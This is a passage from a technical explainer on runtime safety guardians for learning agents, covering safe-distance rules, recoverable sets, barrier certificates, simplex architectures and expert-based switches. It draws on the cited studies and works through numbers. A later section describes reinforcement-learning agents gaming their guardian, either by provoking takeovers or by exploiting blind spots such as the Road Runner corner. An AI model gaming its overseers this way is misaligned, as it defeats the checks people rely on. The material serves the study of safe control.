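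Suppose two cars both travel at 25 metres per second. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. During the response time the rear car covers 12.75 metres and reaches 26 metres per second. It then needs 56.3 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 39.1, so the minimum gap is 30 metres. A guardian with this rule would therefore stop the agent from tailgating at a 10-metre gap even before the front car brakes, which a time-to-collision rule cannot do.

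The safe gap depends heavily on how hard the engineer assumes the front car can brake. A gap of 17 metres is enough if the front car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, but 38 metres is needed if it can brake at 10. Even 38 metres is too short if the front car hits a stationary lorry, because the collision stops it faster than any brakes could, and the rear car needs a total of 69 metres to stop.

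The rear car's own braking matters as much. If poor tyre grip limits its guaranteed braking to 4 metres per second squared, the minimum gap rises from 30 to 58 metres. If an engineer sets a_brake for the worst road, the car has to keep that gap on dry roads too.

Another driver may also pull into the gap and leave the agent too close. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the driver who cut in is responsible, but the agent must still brake until the gap is safe again. No cars collide if every driver obeys the rules. A car that obeys them may still be in a crash if another driver breaks them, but it will not have caused the crash.

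### Simulating the agent's next moves

A formula is enough for a car following another in its lane, but more complex motion, such as a drone's flight among buildings, can be simulated instead. In a lookahead rule, the guardian simulates the next few seconds with the agent in control and takes over if the simulated system reaches an unsafe state. If the sensors give only an approximate position, the guardian can instead calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in during those seconds, and take over if any of those states is unsafe.

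Engineers have used lookahead for purposes such as preventing collisions between aircraft. But it does not guarantee safety, as Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show with a system of only three states:

| Current state | Next state if the agent acts | Next state if the backup policy acts |
|---|---|---|
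| Start | Middle | Start |
| Middle | Crash | Crash |

A guardian that looks one step ahead from Start allows the agent's action because it leads to Middle, which is not a crash. The system then crashes on the next step, whether the agent or the guardian is in control.

Looking two steps ahead would prevent this crash, but any fixed lookahead fails if there are enough states between Start and Crash from which the backup policy cannot escape. For example, an aircraft that has entered a valley too narrow to turn around in and too steep to climb out of may fly uneventfully for minutes before it crashes.

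The same thing happens to the car that needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A one-second simulation first predicts a collision with a wall when the wall is 20 metres away, which is too late for the car to stop. A simulation of more than 1.25 seconds is long enough for this car, but the engineer can know that only by calculating the stopping distance under the backup policy, and a lookahead rule leaves out that calculation. Miller and colleagues also saw lookahead rules break the safety limit in their simulations of vehicles and aircraft.

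### Staying in the recoverable set

A better rule is to ask whether the backup policy could still keep the system safe after the agent's next action. This needs a more exact definition of a recoverable set. A set R is recoverable if

1. it contains no unsafe state, and
2. from every state in R, one step under the backup policy leads to a state in R.

The guardian lets the agent act if the agent's action leads to a state in R. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

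If the system starts in R, it stays safe. When the agent acts, the next state is in R because the guardian has checked that it is. When the backup policy acts, the next state is in R by condition 2. The same argument applies to every later step, so the system never leaves R and, by condition 1, never reaches an unsafe state.

The proof holds for any agent, even an untrained, faulty or malicious one, provided that the guardian predicts the next state correctly and the backup policy behaves as it does in the model.

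In the example, R contains only Start, so the guardian never lets the agent move to Middle. But the rule can also be too strict. In a second example by Miller and colleagues, the agent's action in Middle leads back to Start, and everything else is the same:

| Current state | Next state if the agent acts | Next state if the backup policy acts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Middle | Start |
| Middle | Start | Crash |

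Without the guardian, the agent would move safely between Start and Middle forever. But the backup policy still crashes from Middle, so Middle is not in R, and the guardian never lets the agent act. If every step by the agent earns a reward of 1, the return is 0 instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

If a car's backup policy can only brake, a takeover halfway across a level crossing would leave the car on the rails, so the rule never lets the agent cross, even when no train is near. The guardian is needed because the agent can't be relied on, so the rule can't assume that the agent will finish crossing. The engineer could make the crossing recoverable by improving the backup policy so that it drives to the far side before stopping.

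Calculating R is the harder problem. There is always one largest recoverable set, because any union of recoverable sets is also recoverable, but Miller and colleagues could work out a formula for it only in the simplest of their five kinds of scenario, where one car follows another in a straight line.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves that a set is recoverable without following the system from each state in it. It is a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state. An engineer also has to prove that, while the backup policy is in control,

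dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0

where σ is an increasing function and σ(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero. If h is positive when the backup policy takes over, it never becomes negative, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

For a car heading toward a wall at distance d, with speed v and maximum deceleration a, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance that would be left after full braking. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the distance needed to stop both shrink at the rate v. Their difference h therefore stays constant, so a car that starts braking with h > 0 stops before reaching the wall.

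Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, turn such a function into a switch. At each step, the guardian uses the current value of h and its rates of change to estimate what h will be one step later if the agent's proposed action goes ahead, then subtracts an upper bound on the error. The backup policy takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the system is so near the edge of its permitted range that the error bound might no longer hold.

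For the car at 20 metres per second, with checks every 0.1 seconds, h is 3 metres when the wall is 28 metres away. The guardian lets the car hold its speed for one more step, which lowers h to 1 metre. Holding the speed for another step would lower h to −1 metre, so the guardian brakes instead, and the car stops 1 metre from the wall.

The method needs equations for how the system moves, both under the backup policy and in response to any action the agent may propose. It also requires finding the function h. Damare and colleagues used an automated search that works when the equations of motion are polynomial, and it produced functions with 41 to 92 terms.

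The switch was tested on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The voltage from the solar panels had to stay within 3% of its target. A dummy agent that steadily raised the voltage would have broken the limit after 130.2 steps on average, and the guardian took over after 127.4. Each step lasted 3.2 milliseconds, so the guardian took over about 9 milliseconds before the violation. That is very little wasted time for a rule with a proof behind it, but the simulator also matched the equations unusually well, with an average voltage difference of 0.04% in this set-up.

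The real agent, a neural network, brought the voltage to its target in 68 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 for the backup policy. The real agent never triggered a takeover in those runs, so the evidence about the timing of the switch comes from the dummy agent.

### Black-Box Simplex

Barrier certificates require a backup policy simple enough for engineers to prove things about. Some of the best candidates, such as neural networks, are not. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the problem by checking individual plans during operation instead of the whole backup policy in advance. At each step:

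1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The backup policy produces a plan that begins with this action and then brings the system to safety.
3. The guardian simulates the plan. If the plan is safe forever, the guardian stores it in place of the old one.
4. The system carries out the next command of the stored plan.

If the new plan passes, the system carries out its first command, which is the agent's own action, so the agent stays in control. If the plan fails, or if the simulation takes too long, the system continues with the last plan that passed. For a self-driving car, a plan could be the agent's next action followed by pulling over and stopping.

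The proof resembles the one for recoverable sets. The system starts with a safe plan, and the guardian replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always has one to follow. Mistakes by the backup policy don't break this guarantee, because the guardian rejects its unsafe plans.

The guardian still needs an accurate model of motion, a safe plan to begin with and a way to recognise that a plan will stay safe forever. A parked car stays safe if nothing else moves into it, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Mehmood and colleagues therefore required each plan to end with all the aircraft flying nearly level and every pair moving steadily apart, so that they can never meet if they then fly straight on.

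In the largest test, 15 simulated F-16 fighters started around a circle 90,000 feet across and flew toward the opposite side, with a required separation of 1,500 feet. The backup policy was a set of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for drones. Two aircraft collided when this policy flew them without the guardian. With the guardian, no two came closer than 1,500.5 feet. In a test with four aircraft, the neural networks alone were also safe, keeping the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The guardian let them come within 1,600 feet of each other, so the agent could fly much straighter routes.

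The rule should produce a margin of half a foot when the model is exact, as it was here, but a real aircraft would need a larger one. Computing time is another limit. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor simulating 15 would run less than four times faster than real time. The guardian made a decision every two seconds, so it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight before the next decision, while the aircraft needed almost a minute to reach the middle of the circle. A late check takes control away from the agent, but it doesn't endanger anyone because the old plan still applies.

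*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) combines calculation in advance with checks during operation. The guardian starts with a small recoverable set. When the agent is about to leave it, the guardian checks whether the backup policy would be safe from the new state. If so, it adds that state and those that follow from it to the set, so it never has to check them again.

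In one example, a number x has to stay between −3 and 8, and an agent tries to keep it high. The first recoverable set runs from −1 to 2. When the agent tries to reach 4, the guardian finds that the backup policy would bring x down again, and extends the set to 4. From 6, the backup policy would let x rise past 8, so the set can't be extended the same way. The guardian then searches for a patch, a short series of commands that leads back into the known set. Two commands to move down are enough, and the set grows to 6. One more patch extends it to 8, the highest safe value.

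If the computer is too slow to finish this check in time, the backup policy can take over the first time the agent reaches a given state, while the check runs in the background. The agent can then use the result the next time it reaches that state.

### Handing control back

The proof for recoverable sets holds no matter how often control switches between the guardian and the agent, so a poor rule for returning control does not by itself make the system unsafe. It can still keep the agent from completing its task if the guardian never returns control, or returns it so readily that the two controllers alternate every few steps.

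The instability that Nesti and colleagues warn of can arise even if each controller would steady the system alone. Suppose two controllers each bring a robot back to its path, but first let it swing 20% farther away for one second. If control changes hands every second, the robot makes only the outward swings, and after ten changes it is about six times as far from the path as at the start. A guardian that keeps the robot within the recoverable set stops the swings from growing past the edge of that set, but the robot may spend its time going back and forth inside it.

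*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for robots that sets separate conditions for the guardian to take control and to return it. The guardian checks the system at a fixed interval Δ. It takes over if any possible actions, even ones the agent is unlikely to choose, could make the system unsafe within 2Δ. One Δ covers the wait until the next check, and the other gives the backup policy time to act.

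The programmer defines a smaller set of safer states in which control returns to the agent. From these states, nothing the agent does can make the system unsafe within 2Δ, so the agent keeps control for at least one interval. The backup policy must be able to reach this set from every safe state, or the agent would never get control back.

In their rule for a drone's battery, the guardian takes over and lands the drone when the charge, minus the most the drone could use in 2Δ, might not be enough to land from its greatest height. It returns control only when the charge is above 85%. If it returned control as soon as the takeover condition stopped holding, a drone that had just started charging would take off and have to land again almost at once.

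The same drone also had a guardian for avoiding obstacles. A simulated tour of four points took 10 seconds with the agent alone, which sometimes hit obstacles, and 24 seconds with the backup policy alone. With the guardian switching between them, it took 14 seconds.

Neural Simplex, the system by Phan and colleagues, also leaves a wide gap between the conditions for taking and returning control of its rover. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the guardian takes over when an obstacle is closer than 0.41 metres. It returns control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another takeover for the next four 0.1-second steps.

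The drawback of this wide margin is more time under the backup policy. The guardian took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and in those runs the backup policy drove for about 156 steps on average, or almost 16 seconds. Some of that time went into the manoeuvre, since the backup policy stops the rover, turns it in a random safe direction and drives off that way. If an obstacle comes too close, it brakes fully and starts the manoeuvre again.

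Phan and colleagues instead simulated what the agent would do next, for their pendulum and an artificial pancreas. They point out that this is less cautious than SOTER's condition, because it considers only what this agent would do, not every possible action. Unlike SOTER's condition, it requires a copy of the agent that the guardian can run in simulation.

A third method is a minimum dwell time, which keeps the backup policy in control for a fixed period after each takeover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, used one for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its planned path on a pavement. To set the period, they ran almost 1.2 million simulations of the backup policy from different starting positions. The slowest recovery from inside the set where they let the agent drive took 12.45 seconds, so they used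 that as the dwell time.

They then simulated the robot on a course with square corners, using one fully trained agent and another whose training they had deliberately cut short:

| Controller | Greatest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Half-trained agent alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Half-trained agent with guardian | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |
| Fully trained agent alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
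| Fully trained agent with guardian | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Backup policy alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |

The guardian kept both agents within the limit but slowed them to about the speed of the backup policy. The backup policy drives about 6 metres in 12.45 seconds, and the straight parts of the course were only 7.5 or 10 metres long, so after a takeover at one corner, the agent had hardly any time in control before the next corner. On a gently curving course, the trained agent rarely needed help and kept its full speed.

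In their 2026 paper on recoverable sets that change with the context, Jäger and colleagues replace the fixed wait with a test of the robot's state. They combine its distance from the path and its error in direction into one number, V. They calculate a region around the path in which the backup policy always makes V smaller. The guardian returns control as soon as V is below a set fraction of its value at the edge of this region. In simulation, interventions lasted between 2.3 and 2.8 seconds on average and never more than 4.5 seconds. The robot was also allowed to drive faster than the earlier robot, so these results may not be due to the new rule alone.

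The guardian in the 2026 paper can also choose between two backup policies. One is slower but can recover from further away, and the other returns to the path sooner. Starting with the first and changing to the second let the agent stray 0.44 metres from the path on average before a takeover, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when the guardian used only one of the policies.

### When the model is wrong

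All these proofs are about a model, and the real system can break their assumptions. Desai and colleagues flew their simulated drone for 104 hours. The guardian prevented 109 possible failures, and the agent was in control more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times. In each crash, the switch chose correctly, but the computer did not run the backup policy in time. The proof assumes that the backup policy acts within Δ, which an ordinary operating system does not guarantee. Desai and colleagues expect that a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes.

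The equations of motion can also be wrong. In the 2025 study, the half-trained agent strayed 0.94 metres from the path, although the simulations behind the switch had predicted at most 0.68. Sharp corners caused the difference, because the random paths in those simulations had not included them. More than a million simulated runs are strong evidence about similar situations, but they do not prove what will happen in others.

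The 2026 study measured the effect of an inexact model directly. The guardian predicts where the agent's action will take the robot, and takes over if no backup policy could recover from there. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, predicting a single step of 0.05 seconds was enough to keep the robot within 1 metre of the path, even though the researchers reversed the agent's steering for three seconds in each run. They then injected faults while a real robot drove in circles:

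| Length of the prediction | Interventions | Times the robot broke the 1 m limit | Greatest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, limits on acceleration and the delay before the motors respond. Predicting further ahead makes up for this by triggering the takeover earlier. With a prediction of 0.6 seconds, the robot completed three runs on an urban test track with a neural network driving that had learned from a human driver. It stayed within 0.41 metres of the path and needed about one intervention per run, none longer than 1.05 seconds.

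The 0.6-second margin came from trial and error, as do many thresholds for distance or time-to-collision. Jäger and colleagues want to add the missing effects to the equations so that the proof determines the margin. That would make a calculation that already takes about 100 minutes for each backup policy harder, but it runs before the robot drives. On the robot, the switch takes 0.03 milliseconds per decision on average and 4 milliseconds at worst, out of the 50 available.

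## Switching when an expert would not have taken the action

Peng and colleagues use a statistical switch in Expert Guided Policy Optimization, their method for training a driving agent under a guardian. The switch checks how likely an expert would be to take the agent's proposed action in the same situation, and if that is very unlikely, the expert drives instead. This switch needs neither the list of dangers that distance rules require nor the equations and set of unsafe states that rules based on a model of motion require.

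The expert is a neural network that already drives well. For each state, it gives a probability ρ(a | s) for every action a. The switch is

T(s, a) = 0 if ρ(a | s) ≥ η, otherwise 1

where η is a threshold that the engineer chooses. Take the instructor who brakes before a bend with probability 0.9 and coasts with probability 0.1. With η = 0.05, the student may brake or coast, but the instructor takes over if the student tries to accelerate. With η = 0.2, coasting also triggers a takeover.

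The switch checks the agent's proposed action at every step, so the agent regains control as soon as an action passes, with no waiting period like the one for the delivery robot. Control can switch often, but most handovers should be fairly smooth because the agent has control only when the expert might have taken the same action.

### Tolerance for different steering angles

Steering is continuous, so the expert gives a probability density instead of a separate probability for each angle. Suppose steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the expert's choices follow a bell curve, or Gaussian, with mean m and standard deviation σ:

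ρ(a | s) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) · e^(−(a − m)² / (2σ²))

Setting this equal to η and solving for a gives the largest deviation from the expert's mean that the switch accepts:

|a − m| ≤ σ · √(2 · ln(1 / (η · σ · √(2π))))

Between two rows of parked cars, nearly all the expert's choices may lie close to one angle, with σ = 0.1. At η = 0.05, the square root is 2.96, so the agent may deviate by about 0.30 in either direction. On an empty, wide road, σ might be 0.3. The square root is then 2.56, so the agent may deviate by about 0.77. The tolerance narrows where the expert's choices are consistent, without the switch needing a specific rule for parked cars.

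The two cars near the road edge that the distance rule could not handle show the advantage of this switch. The first is half a metre from the edge and parallel to it. Suppose the expert would steer slightly away, with m = −0.1 and σ = 0.1. The switch accepts anything from about −0.4 to 0.2, so an agent that steers straight ahead keeps control. The second car is 2 metres from the edge but pointing toward it. If the expert would steer away firmly, with m = −0.5 and σ = 0.1, the switch accepts only −0.8 to −0.2. If the agent steers straight ahead, the guardian takes control at once, while there is still room to recover.

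*HAIM-DRL* (2024), a later method for training driving agents under human supervision, compares this switch with a simpler one that triggers a takeover when the agent's action differs from the expert's by more than a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.3, for example, the agent gets as much freedom between parked cars as on an empty road.

### False alarms and missed dangers

The statistical switch measures disagreement with the expert, which is only a proxy for danger. An expert may be consistent for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. If the expert was rewarded in training for staying in the middle of the lane, the switch may reject a harmless position half a metre to the side.

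Some dangers also have more than one good solution. For example, a driver can often pass a stationary car on either side. A Gaussian has only one peak, so a Gaussian expert usually favours one side, and the switch rejects the other even if it is just as safe. A wide Gaussian centred between the two would be worse, because the switch would then accept driving straight into the car.

Even an agent that drives exactly like the expert would cause some takeovers, because the expert occasionally chooses unlikely actions. With η = 0.05, this happens on about 0.3% of steps when σ = 0.1 and about 1% when σ = 0.3. That makes roughly 5 to 16 needless takeovers in an episode of 1,500 steps, the longest that Peng and colleagues allowed.

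If the expert chooses steering and pedal position independently, the density of a combined action is the product of their densities, so a deviation in one reduces the deviation allowed in the other. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for both and η = 0.05, the agent may deviate by 0.34 in steering if it presses the pedal exactly as the expert would, but by only 0.16 if its pedal position is off by 0.3. The tighter steering limit makes sense when a car is going too fast into a bend, but it applies equally when the car is going too slowly.

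The switch misses dangers when the expert is wrong or lacks the necessary information. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, the vehicle detected its surroundings up to 50 metres away. An expert with the same sensors can't detect a pedestrian behind a parked van, so it may drive past at full speed, and the switch will then let the agent do the same.

Small errors can also add up. If the tolerance is 0.3, an agent that steers 0.2 too far to the right passes the check, but repeating this error makes the car drift. As it drifts, the expert would steer further left, so the agent's steering will eventually fail the check. Whether that happens in time depends on how early the expert would begin to correct the drift.

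One remedy is to accumulate evidence over several steps. Xia, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DASH-OPD*, do this in the training of language-model agents, where a large teacher model can take over from a smaller student model. After each of the student's turns, they calculate how much more probable its action was under the student's policy than under the teacher's. They compare the result with earlier turns to get a score z, which is positive if the disagreement is unusually large, and add it to a running total:

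D = max(D + z, 0)

The teacher takes over when D, the running total of the scores, exceeds 10% of the maximum number of turns, which is 3 in a 30-turn task. Scores of 1.5, −0.5, 1.2 and 1.1 would give totals of 1.5, 1.0, 2.2 and 3.3, so the teacher would take over after the fourth turn. A second total, with a threshold a third as high, determines when the student gets control back. On simulated household tasks in a text-based environment, the larger of two students succeeded in 41% of tasks, compared with 38% for the best rival method.

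This switch is meant to produce better training data, and a few bad turns in a text simulation harm nobody. In a car, however, waiting four steps for evidence of a sudden swerve to accumulate would be too slow. A running total might help a safety guardian detect slow drift, but the guardian would still need to check each action.

### An upper limit on the risk during training

Peng and colleagues derived an upper limit on the risk while the agent trains under the guardian. They assume that in every state, the expert's next action leads to an unsafe state with a probability of at most ε. The risk V̂ is the expected number of unsafe steps, with later steps discounted by γ. Their limit is

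V̂ ≤ ε / (1 − γ) · (1 + 1/η + K · γ / (1 − γ))

where K is the width of the range of actions that the switch accepts, in the state where this range is widest. The argument has three steps:

1. If the expert drove alone, its risk would be at most ε on every step. With discounting, this adds up to at most ε/(1 − γ).
2. Every action the switch accepts has a probability of at least η under the expert's policy, but all unsafe actions together have a probability of at most ε. The unsafe part of the accepted range can therefore have a width of at most ε/η.
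3. The guarded car differs from one driven by the expert only when the agent acts. Each such step adds an immediate risk of at most ε/η. It may also put the car in a worse position, which adds a later risk of at most K · γε/(1 − γ). Dividing the sum by 1 − γ gives the extra risk over the whole drive.

The limit is very loose. Peng and colleagues used γ = 0.99. With η = 0.05 and a steering standard deviation of at most 0.3, K is 1.54. The expression in brackets is then 1 + 20 + 152 = 173, so the limit is 173 times the corresponding limit for the expert alone. The risk cannot exceed 100, its value when every step is unsafe, so the limit is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.6%.

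Their expert averaged 1.26 collisions per test episode, or at least 0.00084 per step, since episodes lasted at most 1,500 steps. Setting ε to 0.00084 gives a limit of 14.5, equivalent to an unsafe state every seventh step. In the experiments, collisions during training stayed close to zero.

The proof also makes a mistake in its third step, where it assumes that the agent's probability density cannot exceed 1. A density is a probability per unit of steering, so it can be much higher. For example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its centre.

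This mistake can make the limit wrong. Suppose that in every state, the expert's steering has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and that only steering between 0.695 and 0.705 is unsafe. The expert steers into this range with a probability of about 0.0009. The expert's density there is about 0.09, which is above 0.05, so the switch accepts these actions. An agent that always steers at 0.7 reaches an unsafe state on every step, so its risk is 100, but the formula gives an upper limit of about 15.

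A much stronger result holds if there is a finite list of actions, such as 21 fixed steering positions, and η is greater than ε. The expert would take any accepted action with probability at least η, but takes unsafe actions with probability at most ε. Every accepted action must therefore be safe, which leaves the expert's own mistakes as the only source of risk. The risk is then at most ε/(1 − γ), the same limit as for the expert alone.

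Both results depend on the assumption that the expert is reliable in every state, which cannot be true of real driving. On the last step before an unavoidable crash, every action is unsafe, so the expert's probability of failure is 1. An action can be safe on the next step and still take the car out of the recoverable set. The switch rejects such an action only if the expert would have avoided it.

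There is usually no formula for the probability that a human expert would take each action. *HAIM-DRL* therefore also assumes, rather than proves, that the human rarely fails to take over when the agent proposes an unsafe action.

### The test against a distance rule

Peng and colleagues compared the statistical switch with a hand-written rule that gave the expert control when the car came too close to another vehicle or the road edge. They trained agents in 100 scenes in the MetaDrive simulator for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They then tested the agents without a guardian in 50 other scenes.

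The table also includes three agents from the same study that trained without a guardian. One learned by trial and error with a penalty for collisions. Another used behaviour cloning to copy the expert's actions from 250,000 recorded steps. The third learned from the same recordings by offline reinforcement learning, which estimates the value of actions without trying them.

| Driver | Return | Cost | Success rate |
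|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with the statistical switch | 388.37 ± 10.01 | 0.56 ± 0.35 | 0.85 ± 0.05 |
| Agent trained with the distance rule | 339.10 ± 11.41 | 0.91 ± 0.60 | 0.57 ± 0.09 |
| Agent trained by trial and error with a collision penalty | 333.90 ± 19.00 | 2.21 ± 1.08 | 0.65 ± 0.14 |
| Agent trained by behaviour cloning | 362.18 ± 6.39 | 0.13 ± 0.17 | 0.57 ± 0.12 |
| Agent trained by offline reinforcement learning | 373.95 ± 8.89 | 0.24 ± 0.30 | 0.72 ± 0.11 |
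| Expert | 392.38 ± 99.47 | 1.26 ± 0.57 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |

The study does not define the numbers after the ± signs. If they are standard deviations over the five seeds, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √((s₁² + s₂²)/5), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. With so few runs, a difference of more than about 2.4 standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Measure | Difference between the two switches | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
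|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 49.27 | 6.79 | 7.3 |
| Success rate | 0.28 | 0.046 | 6.1 |
| Cost | 0.35 | 0.31 | 1.1 |

The agents trained with the statistical switch were clearly better at reaching their destinations. They also had fewer collisions on average, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Peng and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of writing rules for every dangerous situation. That is plausible, but a test without the guardian cannot measure how many dangers each switch missed. The behaviour-cloning agent, for example, never had a guardian and still had the lowest cost in the table, partly because it averaged only 15 km/h, compared with 28 km/h for the agent trained with the statistical switch.

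False alarms could also explain the poor result of the distance rule. In this method, the agent is penalized if the expert drives for more than 20 steps (about 4 seconds) per episode on average. A distance rule may trigger whenever the car is near another vehicle, and MetaDrive's roads have dense traffic. The agent may then learn to keep away from other vehicles even when it has to pass them to reach its destination. The number of collisions and interventions during training would help distinguish between these explanations, but the study reports only test results for the rule.

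The study also does not give the distances at which the rule triggered. The instructions for the released code, UCLA-DriveX's *Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO)*, do not list them either, so anyone repeating the comparison has to look for them in the program files. A rule that triggers at 10 metres would behave very differently in dense traffic from one that triggers at 2 metres, and a time-to-collision rule or a safe-distance formula might have done better than either distance rule. The result is good evidence that the statistical switch trains better drivers than this particular rule, but weak evidence about hand-written rules in general.

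### Agents that provoke takeovers

A guardian whose expert drives better than the agent gives the agent a reason to drive badly. Suppose the agent would earn a return of 200 alone and the expert would earn 390. If the agent steers toward the road edge at every step, the expert drives the whole way and the episode earns 390. The return includes reward earned while the expert is driving, so an agent that maximises it may learn to provoke takeovers.

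When Peng and colleagues removed the penalty for interventions, the agent learned to drive straight toward the road edge, and the expert had to take over extremely often. In the test, without the expert, the agent left the road in every episode and never reached its destination.

The full method prevents this by maximising the return subject to a limit C on the average number of intervention steps per episode, which was 20. It subtracts a penalty from the return:

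return − λ · (intervention steps − C)

Suppose the expert in the example would drive for 240 steps. With λ = 1, an agent that provokes takeovers earns 390 − 220 = 170, while one that drives for itself and needs exactly 20 intervention steps still earns 200. Driving independently earns more if λ exceeds 190/220, or about 0.86.

No fixed λ suits the whole of training. If it is too low, the agent may exploit the expert. If it is too high, the agent may care more about avoiding takeovers than about reaching its destination. The method therefore adjusts λ with a PID controller, a standard tool for keeping a measurement near a target. Let δ be the average number of intervention steps minus 20. Then

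λ = 5 · δ + 0.01 · (sum of all δ so far) + 0.1 · (change in δ)

and λ is zero if the result is negative. Suppose the average falls from 32 intervention steps to 30, and the sum of all δ so far is 200. Then λ is 50 + 2 − 0.2 = 51.8. If the average then falls to 15, the first term becomes −25 and the penalty disappears at once. The usual method changes λ a little at a time, so the penalty keeps rising while interventions exceed the limit and stays high for some time afterwards. This can make training unstable.

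Peng and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Return | Cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 388.37 ± 10.01 | 0.56 ± 0.35 | 0.85 ± 0.05 |
| No penalty for interventions | 38.31 ± 3.61 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Penalty without the PID controller | 338.80 ± 16.23 | 0.59 ± 0.40 | 0.67 ± 0.10 |
| No extra preference for the expert's actions | 378.00 ± 6.77 | 0.43 ± 0.54 | 0.80 ± 0.08 |
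| No reward for driving | 379.91 ± 7.87 | 0.43 ± 0.26 | 0.79 ± 0.06 |

The fourth row refers to the part of training that raises the estimated value of the expert's actions and lowers that of the agent's actions in states where the expert took over. Removing it made little difference. Replacing the PID controller reduced the success rate by 18 percentage points, while replacing the statistical switch with the distance rule reduced it by 28. How a method penalises interventions can therefore matter almost as much as the choice of switch.

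In the last row, the agent got no reward for progress or arrival and learned only from the expert's driving and the penalty for causing takeovers. It still reached its destination in 79% of test episodes. An agent can learn a lot from when a guardian intervenes, so a switch with many false alarms may teach it bad habits as well as interrupt it.

The same problem arises with human supervisors. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, warn that an agent may drive off the road on purpose so that a person has to take over. They charge a penalty only at the first step of each takeover, because the action that triggered it is the one the person objected to. The size of the penalty depends on how much the two actions differ in direction:

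penalty = 1 − (agent's action · human's action) / (length of agent's action × length of human's action)

Each action is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If the agent chooses (0.5, 0.5) and the human chooses (0.4, 0.6), the penalty is only 0.02. If the human steers the other way and chooses (−0.5, 0.5), the penalty is 1. People react late, so the agent may already be correcting its mistake when the person takes over. The formula then gives the agent a very small penalty, while a fixed penalty would punish the correction. In the experiments, a fixed penalty gave worse results. But the formula ignores how strong an action is, so an agent that brakes gently when the human brakes hard receives no penalty.

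Penalizing an agent does not always teach it to act safely without a guardian. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that learned to play a snake game with a shield, a guardian that blocks dangerous moves. Some lost 100 points for every blocked move, but without the shield they still played less safely than agents trained without one. This may be because the shield blocked moves that could lead to a collision later, so the agents never experienced the moves that cause one immediately. Some of Hamilton and colleagues' spacecraft agents also remained dependent on their guardian despite penalties.

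Agents can also exploit a guardian by avoiding its interventions. *Trial without Error* (2017) reports an example from the Atari game Road Runner, in which the player is a bird chased by a coyote. The agent had learned to raise its score by getting killed, and a neural network was supposed to block the actions that led to this. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames of training, the agent began moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it waited for the coyote. The network did not recognise the danger in this unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without a guardian.

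A penalty for interventions cannot prevent this second kind of exploitation, because the guardian does not intervene. It may even encourage the agent to look for harmful actions that the switch allows. The statistical switch could allow a harmful action whenever the expert gives it a probability above η. The risk is smaller in driving than in Road Runner because a crash seldom increases the reward, but it could be serious if the agent were rewarded for speed and the expert tolerated driving too close to other cars.

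### The threshold and the quality of the expert

Peng and colleagues found that the agent's performance fell as they raised η above 0.05. A higher threshold gives the agent less freedom to explore. In the extreme case they describe, η = 1, the expert drives all the time and the penalty becomes very large, which damages the training. At η = 0, the expert never takes over and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

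With continuous actions, η = 1 is not necessarily an extreme. The table shows the largest accepted deviation in the steering example:

| Threshold η | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 1.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.23 | Nothing accepted |

At η = 1, an agent may still deviate by up to 0.17 where the expert's choices are most consistent. Where they vary most, with σ = 0.6, no action reaches a density of 1, so the expert always takes over. A high threshold reverses the purpose of the switch, because the agent loses all freedom in the situations where the expert considers many actions acceptable.

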